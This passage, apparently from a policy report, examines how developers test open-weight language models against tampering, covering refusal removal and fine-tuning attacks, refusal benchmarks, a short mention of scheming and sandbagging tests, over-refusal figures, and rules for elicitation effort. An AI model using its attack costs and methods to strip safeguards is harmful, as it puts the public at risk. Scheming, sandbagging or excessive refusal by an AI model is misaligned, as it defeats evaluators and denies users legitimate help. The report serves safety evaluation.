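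*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* applies a similar check to abliteration. Because a full search over settings might overstate the strength of a single attack, the researchers also tried small numbers of settings, chosen either at random or by their results on separate validation questions. Abliteration remained effective, so its success did not depend on picking the best result from many attempts.

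The evaluator should also repeat the winning attack from the start with several new seeds, because the model may have scored well by chance, which doesn't help an attacker. A lucky training run can also produce a model that really is more dangerous. A worst-case estimate has to include that model, because an attacker can keep it.

Suppose one attack run scores 60% and four repeats with new seeds score about 50%. The evaluator tests the saved model from the 60% run on a fresh set of questions. If it scores about 50%, the original result was mostly noise. If it scores about 60% again, the attack sometimes produces a stronger model, and the worst case is about 60%. The repeats then give a rough idea of how many attempts an attacker would need. Reporting only the average of the five runs would hide the danger, but readers couldn't tell from the first score alone whether the danger was real.

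### What a report has to state

Readers can judge whether a result is overfitted only if the evaluators give enough detail about how they got it. At a minimum, a report should state:

- where the training data and test questions came from, how the evaluators looked for overlap, and what they removed
- which websites and tools the model could use during the test
- which questions the evaluators used to choose the settings and the stopping point, and whether the final score comes from different ones
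- how much the score rose after similar training on harmless material
- how the attack changed the model's general ability, and how much loss the evaluators allowed
- which attacks the safeguard's developers knew about, and who chose the others
- how many settings, saved versions and seeds the evaluators tried, with the range of scores as well as the best one
- how many questions the test had, and the result of testing the winner again on new ones

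## What do developers report, and what do rules and guidance ask for?

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The technical reports for most other leading open-weight models included no tampering tests of any kind. Other companies may have run such tests without publishing the results.

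Developers have no standard testing procedure. Researchers measure attacks in steps, tokens, computation or human effort, and no public toolkit yet covers every way of altering a model. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may therefore overlook harm that an altered copy could do, and may learn to pass whatever tests are in use by adding superficial safeguards.

At least one other developer has since reported fine-tuning an open-weight model to test it before release, but did not go as far as OpenAI.

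### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, a US company that also sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion per token, because it passes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token.

Thinking Machines Lab reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it ran its own evaluations of the models, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and carried out a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do. For the study, it trained both models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, then repeated its tests in dangerous fields. It reported no new uplift for people trying to cause harm. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls the altered models "refusal-suppressed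 variants" and describes them as a way to estimate what Inkling can do without its safeguards.

The statement by Casper and colleagues is therefore out of date if Inkling counts as a frontier model, though Thinking Machines says that neither Inkling model is among the most capable at the frontier. The company's study corresponds only to the first stage of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, in which OpenAI removed the refusals. Thinking Machines doesn't describe any training to make Inkling better at biology or hacking. Its study could reveal dangerous knowledge that Inkling already had, but not what the model could learn from an attacker's data.

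The company also gives no scores, training steps or amount of computation for the study, which makes the result hard to interpret. Inkling may have had little dangerous knowledge to reveal, or the fine-tuning may have damaged the model. Readers can't tell which without general benchmark scores from before and after the fine-tuning.

Among the outside organisations, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how Inkling treated vulnerable users. Together they covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's outside reviewers, but OpenAI asked its reviewers to criticise the fine-tuning method itself, and METR published its criticisms.

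Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on marginal risk, concluding that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing danger easier to exploit, since the model accepts images and sound and is easy to customise. The company calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

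#### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines recommends widening access to a capable model gradually. A developer could start by letting a small group use the model on the company's servers, then open it to the public with monitoring, and release the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before releasing the weights, the developer could also offer a hosted fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model on their own data while the company watches for misuse and can cut off their access.

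Such a stage could show the developer what real customers try to turn the model into, which a laboratory test can't. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using a fine-tuning service for this purpose will usually not want to restrict the training data, because that would hide the misuse it wants to observe. It would therefore have to let some customers train harmful versions on its own machines. This is less risky than releasing the weights, since the developer can delete those versions.

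Inkling does not seem to have had a public trial of this kind. Its model card lists Tinker access and downloadable weights under one release date. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or stop it from doing so. It plans to publish a more detailed framework.

### Meta's open Muse models

Meta released two open-weight Muse models in 2026, Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open on 15 October. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* describes Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter version derived from Muse Spark, Meta's closed model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark.

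Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), covers safety only briefly. Meta gave the model additional safety training because it was releasing the weights, and says the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also says the model met the release thresholds in its own framework. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement does not mention adversarial fine-tuning.

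Fine-tuning usually removes safeguards like additional safety training. In its announcement, Meta recommends software for customising the model, and PyTorch says this software supports both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These are legitimate uses of an open model, but they also mean that users had tools from the first day for the two main kinds of training that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

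Publishing the full report after release is a bigger problem for an open model than for a closed one. Meta has promised to explain its deployment decisions and the shortcomings of its evaluations in its safety reports. If the report helps an outside expert find a serious flaw in Muse Spark Open, Meta won't be able to recall the model.

#### Ratings from an earlier model

Meta had already published reports on earlier, closed versions of Muse Spark. The first supported a decision to use the model within Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta tested version 1.1 for chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and ran some of the tests on a variant that had never had refusal training.

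If Meta did the same for version 1.2, it would have a good estimate of what an attacker could gain by removing the refusals. A model that has never learned to refuse may be a better test than one fine-tuned to stop refusing, because it hasn't been damaged by that fine-tuning. Meta would still need to train the model further in a dangerous field to learn how much capability an attacker could add.

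A developer can sometimes infer a small model's rating from a larger model's. If a thoroughly elicited large model falls below a capability threshold, a smaller model derived from it probably will too. The inference fails if the large model passed only because of filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, since neither comes with the weights. It also does not account for the cost of retraining, which is much lower for a 30-billion-parameter model than for one with 816 billion.

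*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers not rely on old assessments by default. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, jointly wrote the framework. It recommends repeating the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release. Under that rule, moving Muse Spark from Meta's servers to public download would require new tests even if the weights stayed the same.

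### Refusal scores for other leading models

Refusal tests are easy to run on a released model, and Thinking Machines published results for several competitors' models alongside its own. It used two tests, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. FORTRESS uses hostile prompts about threats to national security and public safety, and similar but harmless prompts to check for excessive refusal. StrongREJECT was also used in the TamperBench study, but a high score here means a safe model rather than a harmful one. The table combines figures from the Inkling card and from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

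| Model | FORTRESS, hostile prompts | FORTRESS, harmless prompts | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5 397B | 77.3% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Z.ai GLM 5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
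| Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 | 64.8% | 94.6% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

These models' StrongREJECT scores differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, while their scores on hostile FORTRESS prompts differ by as much as 50 points. A developer who reported only StrongREJECT could make DeepSeek V4 Pro look as cautious as Inkling.

A model can also score high on hostile prompts by refusing too much. Claude Fable 5, a closed model in the same comparison, scored 96.0% on the hostile prompts but only 55.1% on the harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst on the hostile prompts and best on the harmless ones.

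Like other refusal scores, these do not rank the models by how dangerous they would be after tampering. An attacker choosing among the models in the table would care less about how often each one refuses than about how much knowledge it contains and how well it can be trained further.

### Not reported and not done

The next table compares what developers have published about three releases. The column for Muse Spark Open covers only Meta's announcement, and the separate model card may contain more.

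| | gpt-oss | Inkling | Muse Spark Open, announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests | Results published | Scores published | "Strong safeguards", without scores |
| Refusal removal | Reinforcement learning, with results | Fine-tuning, without scores | Not mentioned |
| Training in dangerous skills | Biology and hacking | None described | Not mentioned |
| Steps or computation | Budget of the assumed attacker, but not the steps or money used | Not given | Not mentioned |
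| Outside review | Three parties reviewed the method, and one also tested the model | Four organisations tested the model | Not mentioned |

A company may have run a test even if its entry is "not mentioned" or similar. It may leave out an attack because the details would help someone repeat it, as OpenAI did with parts of its method. It may also have commercial reasons for secrecy, or it may publish the results later. But readers can't credit a company for a test it hasn't reported. If neither reports its tests, a company that spent a million dollars attacking its model has the same public record as one that spent nothing.

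Developers would remove much of this uncertainty by stating which tests they left out. A statement such as "We removed the refusals but did not train the model in biology" contains nothing an attacker could use. The number of training steps is also fairly safe to publish, because an attacker can easily try several values. Publishing the training data calls for more caution, because assembling it may be the hardest part of the work.

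Besides the step count, a useful report would give the batch size, the total tokens, the hours on each kind of chip, and the number of failed runs before the best one.

### Tests by outsiders after release

Once the weights are public, outsiders can run tests that the developer omitted. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. The test involved no fine-tuning and measured only whether the models complied.

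The UK AI Security Institute has taken part in research that involved fine-tuning models, including the Deep Ignorance study and the sandbagging exercise. In both, the researchers worked on models they had built or altered for the experiment. Hossain and colleagues attacked models that companies had already released, but nearly all of those models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Much of the public evidence on tampering therefore comes from models far smaller than Inkling or Muse Spark Open. Casper and colleagues say computing cost is a particular obstacle to testing tampering across thousands of models. They suggest tools for tracing a model's ancestry could help. If evaluators can tell that 500 uploads are copies of one altered model, they need to attack only one of them.

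Outside tests also come too late to affect the release of the model being tested. Their results can serve as a warning to people defending against the model and inform decisions about its successor.

### What the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework recommends

Tse and colleagues go further than most guidance. They say developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step" before an open-weight release. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal activity. They would extend the attacks beyond fine-tuning to steering, pruning, compression, merging with other models and several other kinds of tampering.

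The framework divides potential attackers into four types:

| Type | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run existing software and published jailbreaks, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Use LoRA, fine-tuning and editing tools on a single server |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the full model and build software around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's |

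An open release makes the model available to all four groups at once, and they can help one another. A professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result, which an ordinary user can then run without the team's skills. Tse and colleagues therefore say developers should measure an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss came close to this demanding standard but included no large expert dataset and no further pre-training. Removing refusals alone, as in the Inkling study, is closer to what a skilled developer could do. The framework describes each attacker's resources but gives no number of steps or budget, so two companies could both claim to meet the standard after very different amounts of work.

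#### The cost of attacking a very large model

Tse and colleagues argue that retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Inkling gives a way to check whether retraining does require that much computing power and expertise.

The estimate used earlier for the Deep Ignorance attack also works for a model like Inkling, but the relevant size is the 41 billion parameters that the model uses for each token. Training it on the same 300 million tokens would take about

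6 × 41 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to about 51 GPU-hours, or roughly $200 at $4 per GPU-hour. Models with this design are harder to train efficiently, so the real cost could be several times higher. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would be about $2,000.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. According to its model card, Inkling needs 2 terabytes of memory on graphics chips to run in its standard format, which means 16 Nvidia H200s or 8 newer B300s. Full fine-tuning needs several times more, though LoRA needs much less than full fine-tuning, and a compressed version of Inkling fits in 600 gigabytes. Eight B300s fit in one server, so someone in the framework's second group may be able to fine-tune Inkling with rented equipment.

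The price of computation is therefore a weak barrier even at this size. Expertise and good data may be stronger barriers, as they seem to be for smaller models. Running an altered copy is even easier than making one. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, and removing its refusals wouldn't make it larger.

#### How the amount of testing varies

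Tse and colleagues propose matching the evaluation effort to how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. One that equals them would need standard tests, and one well below them could have a simplified evaluation. This would spare small developers an expensive evaluation that would probably find little.

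But a developer has to know how capable the model is to choose the category. If it relies on the unaltered model's scores, it may choose the simplified evaluation and skip the fine-tuning that would have shown the model to be more dangerous. Inkling scored 29.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, while Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%. A gap that large makes it less likely that Inkling is much more dangerous than its scores suggest, but an attacker might still make it more dangerous in a single field by training it for that field. A short fine-tuning test in the dangerous fields would be a safer way to choose the category than a general benchmark.

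The framework also advises developers to estimate, before training a model, how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues say this gap tends to grow with model size, so a company planning a much larger model shouldn't assume that the gap it measured on its last one will stay the same.

A fine-tuning attack can show that a model is capable of at least a certain score, but it can't show that a better attack would fail. Its result is therefore a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour, as with ordinary tests, though usually a higher and more useful one. Tse and colleagues expect too much from tampering tests when they write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound.

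#### Deciding whether to release

The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may openly release a green-zone model only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and versions that others might maliciously fine-tune. They should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and suspend the release of a red-zone model.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Selected security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its servers, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe the release without saying whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning. Since Z.ai helped write the framework, its releases would be a natural place to show what that necessary step involves.

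Other guidance puts more weight on building safeguards than on trying to break them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers of open-weight models to build protections into the model itself, and cites TAR and unlearning as promising but early examples. Qi and colleagues had already shown that slightly different training settings could defeat TAR. Recommending safeguards is much more useful if developers are also required to have someone else attack them. Casper and colleagues compared four earlier overviews of technical safeguards for open models, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, and found that three covered tampering tests.

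### European and American rules

The framework is not binding, but the European Union's AI Act is binding on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements, but TechCentral.ie explains that a model with systemic risk must meet all the requirements whatever its licence. The European Commission can require assessments before release and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover.

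The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below that threshold. Its training took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if each GPU ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The presumption therefore probably doesn't cover the only open-weight model whose developer has documented a long attack on it, though the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

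The details of testing are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that keeps the risk of under-elicitation low. The chapter lists fine-tuning among the possible techniques, along with prompting, scaffolds, tools and extra computation. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being studied. They must also match the tools and scaffolds they expect ordinary users to have.

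The code has no separate elicitation test for open-weight models, but signatories must make their safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they plan to distribute the model. Attackers can alter the weights of an open-weight model, so a test that matches a realistic attacker would usually need to alter them too.

The chapter sets no number of training steps and no budget for the attack, so the effort required depends largely on which attacker the developer considers relevant. Abliteration and a few prompts might be enough to simulate a hobbyist, while simulating a well-funded group with biologists would take something closer to OpenAI's exercise or more extensive. A regulator who wanted to challenge the result would first have to challenge the developer's choice of attacker.

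Signing the code is voluntary, and TechCentral.ie reports that Meta has refused. Meta is still subject to the Act and would have to show by other means that it meets any duties that apply to Muse Spark Open.

US guidance is voluntary too. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks developers to consider who might misuse a model and what they could do with it, and to judge the risk against what is already available. It leaves the amount of fine-tuning to the developer. The US order of 2 June 2026 on pre-release review is also voluntary, so it does not require a company to submit an open-weight model before publishing it.

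## How much elicitation effort is enough?

The EU's code, other guidance and company policies mostly leave the amount of elicitation effort to the developer. Researchers and companies have suggested several rules for setting it, and two sensible rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

Suppose a developer has decided not to release the weights of any model that scores 60% or more on a test of hazardous biology. It removes a model's refusals, fine-tunes the model on relevant papers, and tests the versions it saves along the way:

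| Training steps | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 45 | 52 | 56 | 57 |

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of 3 points in either direction, which requires about 1,050 questions. With 52 questions, the number in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, the interval would be about 13 points in either direction, and the developer could hardly tell a score of 57 from a score of 60.

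### Matching the likeliest misuser

One rule is to work about as hard as the people most likely to misuse the model. The EU's code comes close to this when it asks evaluators to match the likely misusers in each scenario. Most such people have little time, money or training, and a developer who tried to imitate every possible attacker would never finish. If the developer in the example expects hobbyists with free software, it might look at the score of 52 after 100 steps and release the model. If it expects a skilled team, it might look at the score of 56 after 1,000 steps and still release it.

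However, the most likely misuser is rarely the one who could do the most damage. A thousand hobbyists might each get the model to score 52 while one well-funded group gets it to score 57. If the group uploads its version, the hobbyists can download it and have a model that scores 57 too. The developer's forecast also has to hold for as long as copies of the model exist. Removing refusals took some skill until Heretic reduced it to a single command.

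OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss sets a somewhat higher standard, calling for tests of a "reasonable range" of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. That range can include many attacks that are unlikely, but developers can still disagree about what is reasonable.

A law could avoid argument over how much elicitation effort is enough by setting an amount of computation. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) cite California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have applied the same rules to fine-tuned versions of a model as to the original if the fine-tuning stayed within a set amount of computation. Regulators could check such a limit fairly easily. But computation is usually the cheapest part of an attack, so the limit would do little to specify how much skill or data evaluators should use.

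### Using the developer's best methods

OpenAI used its most effective training methods on gpt-oss to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do with it. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it. A developer knows its model better than almost anyone else, so if its specialists can't push the model over a threshold, few outsiders are likely to manage it soon.

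In the example, the developer's best result is 57, with a confidence interval from 54 to 60. The developer would release the model if it compared only the 57 with the threshold of 60. If it required the whole interval to fall below 60, it would have to hold the model back or test it on more questions.

A score obtained this way depends on the developer's skill as well as on the model. A company bad at fine-tuning will get lower scores and find it easier to justify a release. Even a skilled company works to a deadline, while attackers can keep working on a released model for years. METR reported that OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. An AI company may also know less than its attackers about biology or hacking.

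The obvious way to check such an estimate is to compare it with what outsiders later achieve. No published study appears to have done this for gpt-oss, more than a year after its release, so it is unclear how close OpenAI came to the model's real limit. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel mention in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions, which have had their refusals removed, have appeared. But OpenAI had already removed the refusals in its own tests, so the useful comparison would be with the highest scores that outsiders can reach in biology and hacking. Part of this comparison would be easy to make, since Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that OpenAI used to decide when to stop training, is public.

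### Continuing until the scores stop rising

Evaluators can also keep adding effort until it no longer helps. For hacking tests, Wei and colleagues recommend raising both the number of attempts at each challenge and the number of actions allowed per attempt until the score levels off, and publishing evidence that it has. The earlier tests they reviewed often used a fixed number of attempts, such as 12 for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

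The same rule could apply to training steps. The rule doesn't require the developer to guess who will attack the model, and readers can judge for themselves whether the curve is flat.

In practice, noise makes it hard to tell when a curve has levelled off. If two scores each have an interval of 3 points either way and their errors are independent, the interval for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

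either way. In the example, the gain over the first 100 steps is 7 points, which is clearly more than noise. The gain from 100 to 1,000 steps is 4 points, which might not be. A developer who stops at the first gain it can't distinguish from noise would therefore stop at 1,000 steps and report 56.

But the model answers the same questions each time, so much of the error cancels out when two scores are compared. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the interval for the difference shrinks to 2.1 points either way. The gain of 4 points is then probably real, and the developer should continue to 10,000 steps, where the gain is only 1 point. Two careful analysts could choose different stopping points from the same data.

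It is safer to continue until the results rule out a gain that would matter. With an interval of 2.1, the last tenfold increase in steps could have added as much as 3.1 points. Another gain of that size would take the model from 57 to just over 60. The developer would need more questions or a longer run before treating the curve as flat.

A flat curve also shows only that one method has stopped improving the score. When Wei and colleagues had a model revise its instructions after each failed attempt, it solved more challenges than when it just tried again. An evaluator who had only increased the number of retries would have stopped at too low a score. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts. Five passes through this dataset improved its results on new challenges, but ten passes made its attempts less varied, which lowered its score when it was allowed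 many tries. The hardened Qwen model described earlier hardly changed for hundreds of steps and then improved sharply. When a curve flattens or falls, evaluators should try at least one different method before they stop.

### Adding a margin for later improvement

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but can't recall them once they are public. Attackers will be able to use methods that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests, so a model that scored just below a threshold may later exceed it.

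Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much difference such methods had made up to that time. They looked at techniques that people apply after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a browser or to choose among several answers. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain:

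compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C*′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. For example, the makers of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. The extra training took about 0.1% of the computation used for the original training.

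When no pair of models gave a direct comparison, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated the gain from a trend. In one study, a better way of checking answers raised a maths score by 8 points. Using about 200 times as much training computation had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, 8 points are worth a factor of

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

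These estimates are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments, and the researchers who invented each technique may have chosen tests on which it did well. A gain can also look huge on a test where more training barely helps. Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques bring diminishing returns when combined, so multiplying the individual gains would overstate the total. The survey is also old. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so attackers can't get the full gains from those techniques again.

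Newer measurements are narrower. Wei and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 36 hacking challenges kept out of its training, and it solved 58% of them in one attempt. Using one H100 GPU for eight hours, at a cost of less than $36, they raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies that the model solved over 81% of the challenges.

Part of that improvement came from allowing many attempts instead of one, which wouldn't help an attacker facing a login page that locks after a few failures. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss already allowed 12 attempts per challenge, and trying other methods raised the results by no more than four points.

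Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few examples and giving a model more time to reason have both raised performance well above what developers advertised. They call the unused room for improvement a "capability overhang" and say researchers understand it poorly in open-weight models. Data from stronger models can also improve older open ones long after release.

#### Turning the estimates into a margin

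If the developer knows how quickly scores on its test rise with training computation, it can turn a compute-equivalent gain *G* into points:

margin = s × log₁₀(G)

where *s* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in computation adds. Suppose *s* is 10. Later techniques with a combined gain of 2 would add 3 points, a gain of 2.5 would add 4, and a gain of 5 would add 7. *G* should include only improvements the developer hasn't already made, because the others are already in the score.

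In the example, a gain of 2 would take the model from 57 to 60. Many individual techniques in the 2023 survey had gains of more than 5. Even allowing for the survey's weaknesses, it seems optimistic to assume that all the techniques invented during the model's lifetime will together produce a gain of less than 2. A developer who chose a margin of 4 points would hold the model back.

Anthropic built a safety margin into its 2023 policy by setting a low bar for treating a model as dangerous. A model passed a task if it succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and it reached a threshold if it passed half the tasks. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company may need a smaller margin if it can watch how people use a model and block dangerous uses. Developers of open-weight models can do neither, so by the same reasoning they need a larger one. Tse and colleagues also think an open-weight model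 should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, but they don't say how much lower.

Nobody knows the right size for the margin. If it is too large, it will block useful models that would never have crossed the threshold. A developer that holds a model back can still release it later. Thinking Machines Lab points out that such a model may become less risky as defences improve, and new evidence could then justify releasing the weights. But the model will be less useful by then, and people who could have used it for research or defence will have had to wait.

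#### The example under each rule

| Rule | Result that counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Match a hobbyist | 52 | Release |
| Use the developer's best methods, best estimate only | 57 | Release |
| Use the developer's best methods, whole interval below 60 | 54 to 60 | Hold back or add questions |
| Stop at the first gain that could be noise | 56 or 57, depending on the analysis | Release |
| Add a margin of 4 points | 57 + 4 = 61 | Hold back |

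The rules give different results because the model scores so close to the threshold. If its highest score had been 30, all the rules would have allowed the release. If it had scored 65 before any training, a developer would have had no reason to train it.

### Does a small marginal risk justify less effort?

Developers sometimes argue that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another would prevent little harm, so extensive testing may look unnecessary.

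Without elicitation, a developer can't know how much a model adds beyond its rivals. Suppose the model in the example has one serious rival, and both score 45 after their refusals are removed. Fine-tuning raises the new model's score to 57 but the rival's only to 50, a difference the developer would miss by only removing refusals.

| What the developer fine-tunes | New model | Rival | Difference |
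|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Only the new model | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| Both models equally | 57 | 50 | 7 |

A developer who skipped the fine-tuning would report no added risk, when the real difference is 7 points. Fine-tuning only the new model exaggerates the difference, but that at least errs on the side of caution. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals this way because Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival. When a rival matched gpt-oss despite this disadvantage, they could be more confident that it was as capable.

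Models with the same score can pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues note that they may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, or in how often they hallucinate. A model that runs on a laptop could give many more people access to an existing ability.

Özcan and colleagues object that the models already available are "a moving target" for comparison. They add that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. Three outside parties reviewed its methods, but METR was not asked to review the release decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If the next developer uses those models as its baseline, it will be comparing its own model with ones for which nobody has published worst-case results.

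A series of small increases can also add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 48 and each new release scores 3 points more:

48 → 51 → 54 → 57 → 60

If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has an uncertainty of 4.2 points, which is larger than each increase. Every developer could therefore truthfully report that its model was not detectably more dangerous than the last, even though the fourth release would reach the threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their paper on gpt-oss, saying that developers should consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could reach "high or critical levels" without any single large jump.

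Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A fixed threshold deals with the problem more directly, since the fourth developer would have to compare its model with the threshold of 60 instead of the previous model's 57. Marginal risk can still be a reason to release a model, but only after the developer has estimated how dangerous that model could become.

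### Objections to heavy testing

Small developers may not be able to afford a long evaluation. Testing every attack would be too expensive even for large companies, and Stephen Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know which combinations of attacks and settings are necessary and which are redundant. Casper also said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that the field was unsure which tampering tests were best. A rule that required every test would waste a lot of money.

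Anyone who can train a powerful model from scratch can afford the computation for the basic tests. The gpt-oss training run cost an estimated $4.2 million, and 1% of that, $42,000, would pay for a great many short fine-tuning runs. Expert time and data cost more, but a developer needs them mainly when its model is close to a threshold.

That reply doesn't help a small company that retrains someone else's model, because the company never had a large training budget. METR's example of a biology start-up shows why such a company can't be exempt, since its retraining might make the model dangerous. It could at least run the same dangerous-capability tests before and after its own training, and ask for outside help if the scores rise sharply.

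Another worry is that evaluators have to create a maliciously fine-tuned model, which someone could steal or leak. A detailed paper could also teach attackers how to make their own. Wallace and colleagues kept their fine-tuned weights private and judged that the benefits of publishing a general account of the process outweighed the help it gave attackers.

How much danger the testing itself creates depends on the test. Removing refusals creates little new danger when free tools already do it, but an expert dataset on biological weapons could be more dangerous than the model that learns from it. Evaluators can limit the risk by keeping this material on isolated machines, restricting who can use it, and deleting what they no longer need. They can also stop once a model has clearly crossed the threshold, because measuring how far past it the model can go would add danger without changing the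 release decision.

Extra training may also achieve very little if a model is already well trained, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss in cybersecurity.

This is a good reason to start with a short trial, but not to skip elicitation. In biology, removing refusals and adding a browser made a large difference to the same model. In hacking, Wei and colleagues also found large gains from methods that left the weights unchanged. A developer can't tell whether elicitation will make a large difference to its own model until it tries a few low-effort methods. If these don't raise the score and it is far below the threshold, the developer can reasonably stop.

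Finally, a developer that doesn't claim its model's refusals resist tampering has little reason to measure how many steps of tampering they withstand. It can remove the refusals with the quickest method that doesn't damage the model and spend its time measuring dangerous abilities.

The full set of tampering attacks is necessary when the developer relies on a safeguard to justify the release. For example, a company that says it has filtered hazardous biology out of the training data should have to show what happens when someone trains the model on that material.

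### What success and failure show

A developer learns much more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If a $50 attack takes the model over the threshold, and the result is repeated on new questions, the developer knows that attackers can do the same. More expensive tests can't reverse that finding, though the threshold itself may be badly chosen. If a $1 million attack fails, the developer has learned only that this attack, with this data and these settings, didn't work.

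Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a failure is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that someone could get the model over the threshold. Let *d* be the chance that the evaluators' attack would succeed if so. After the attack fails, the chance that the model can still cross the threshold is

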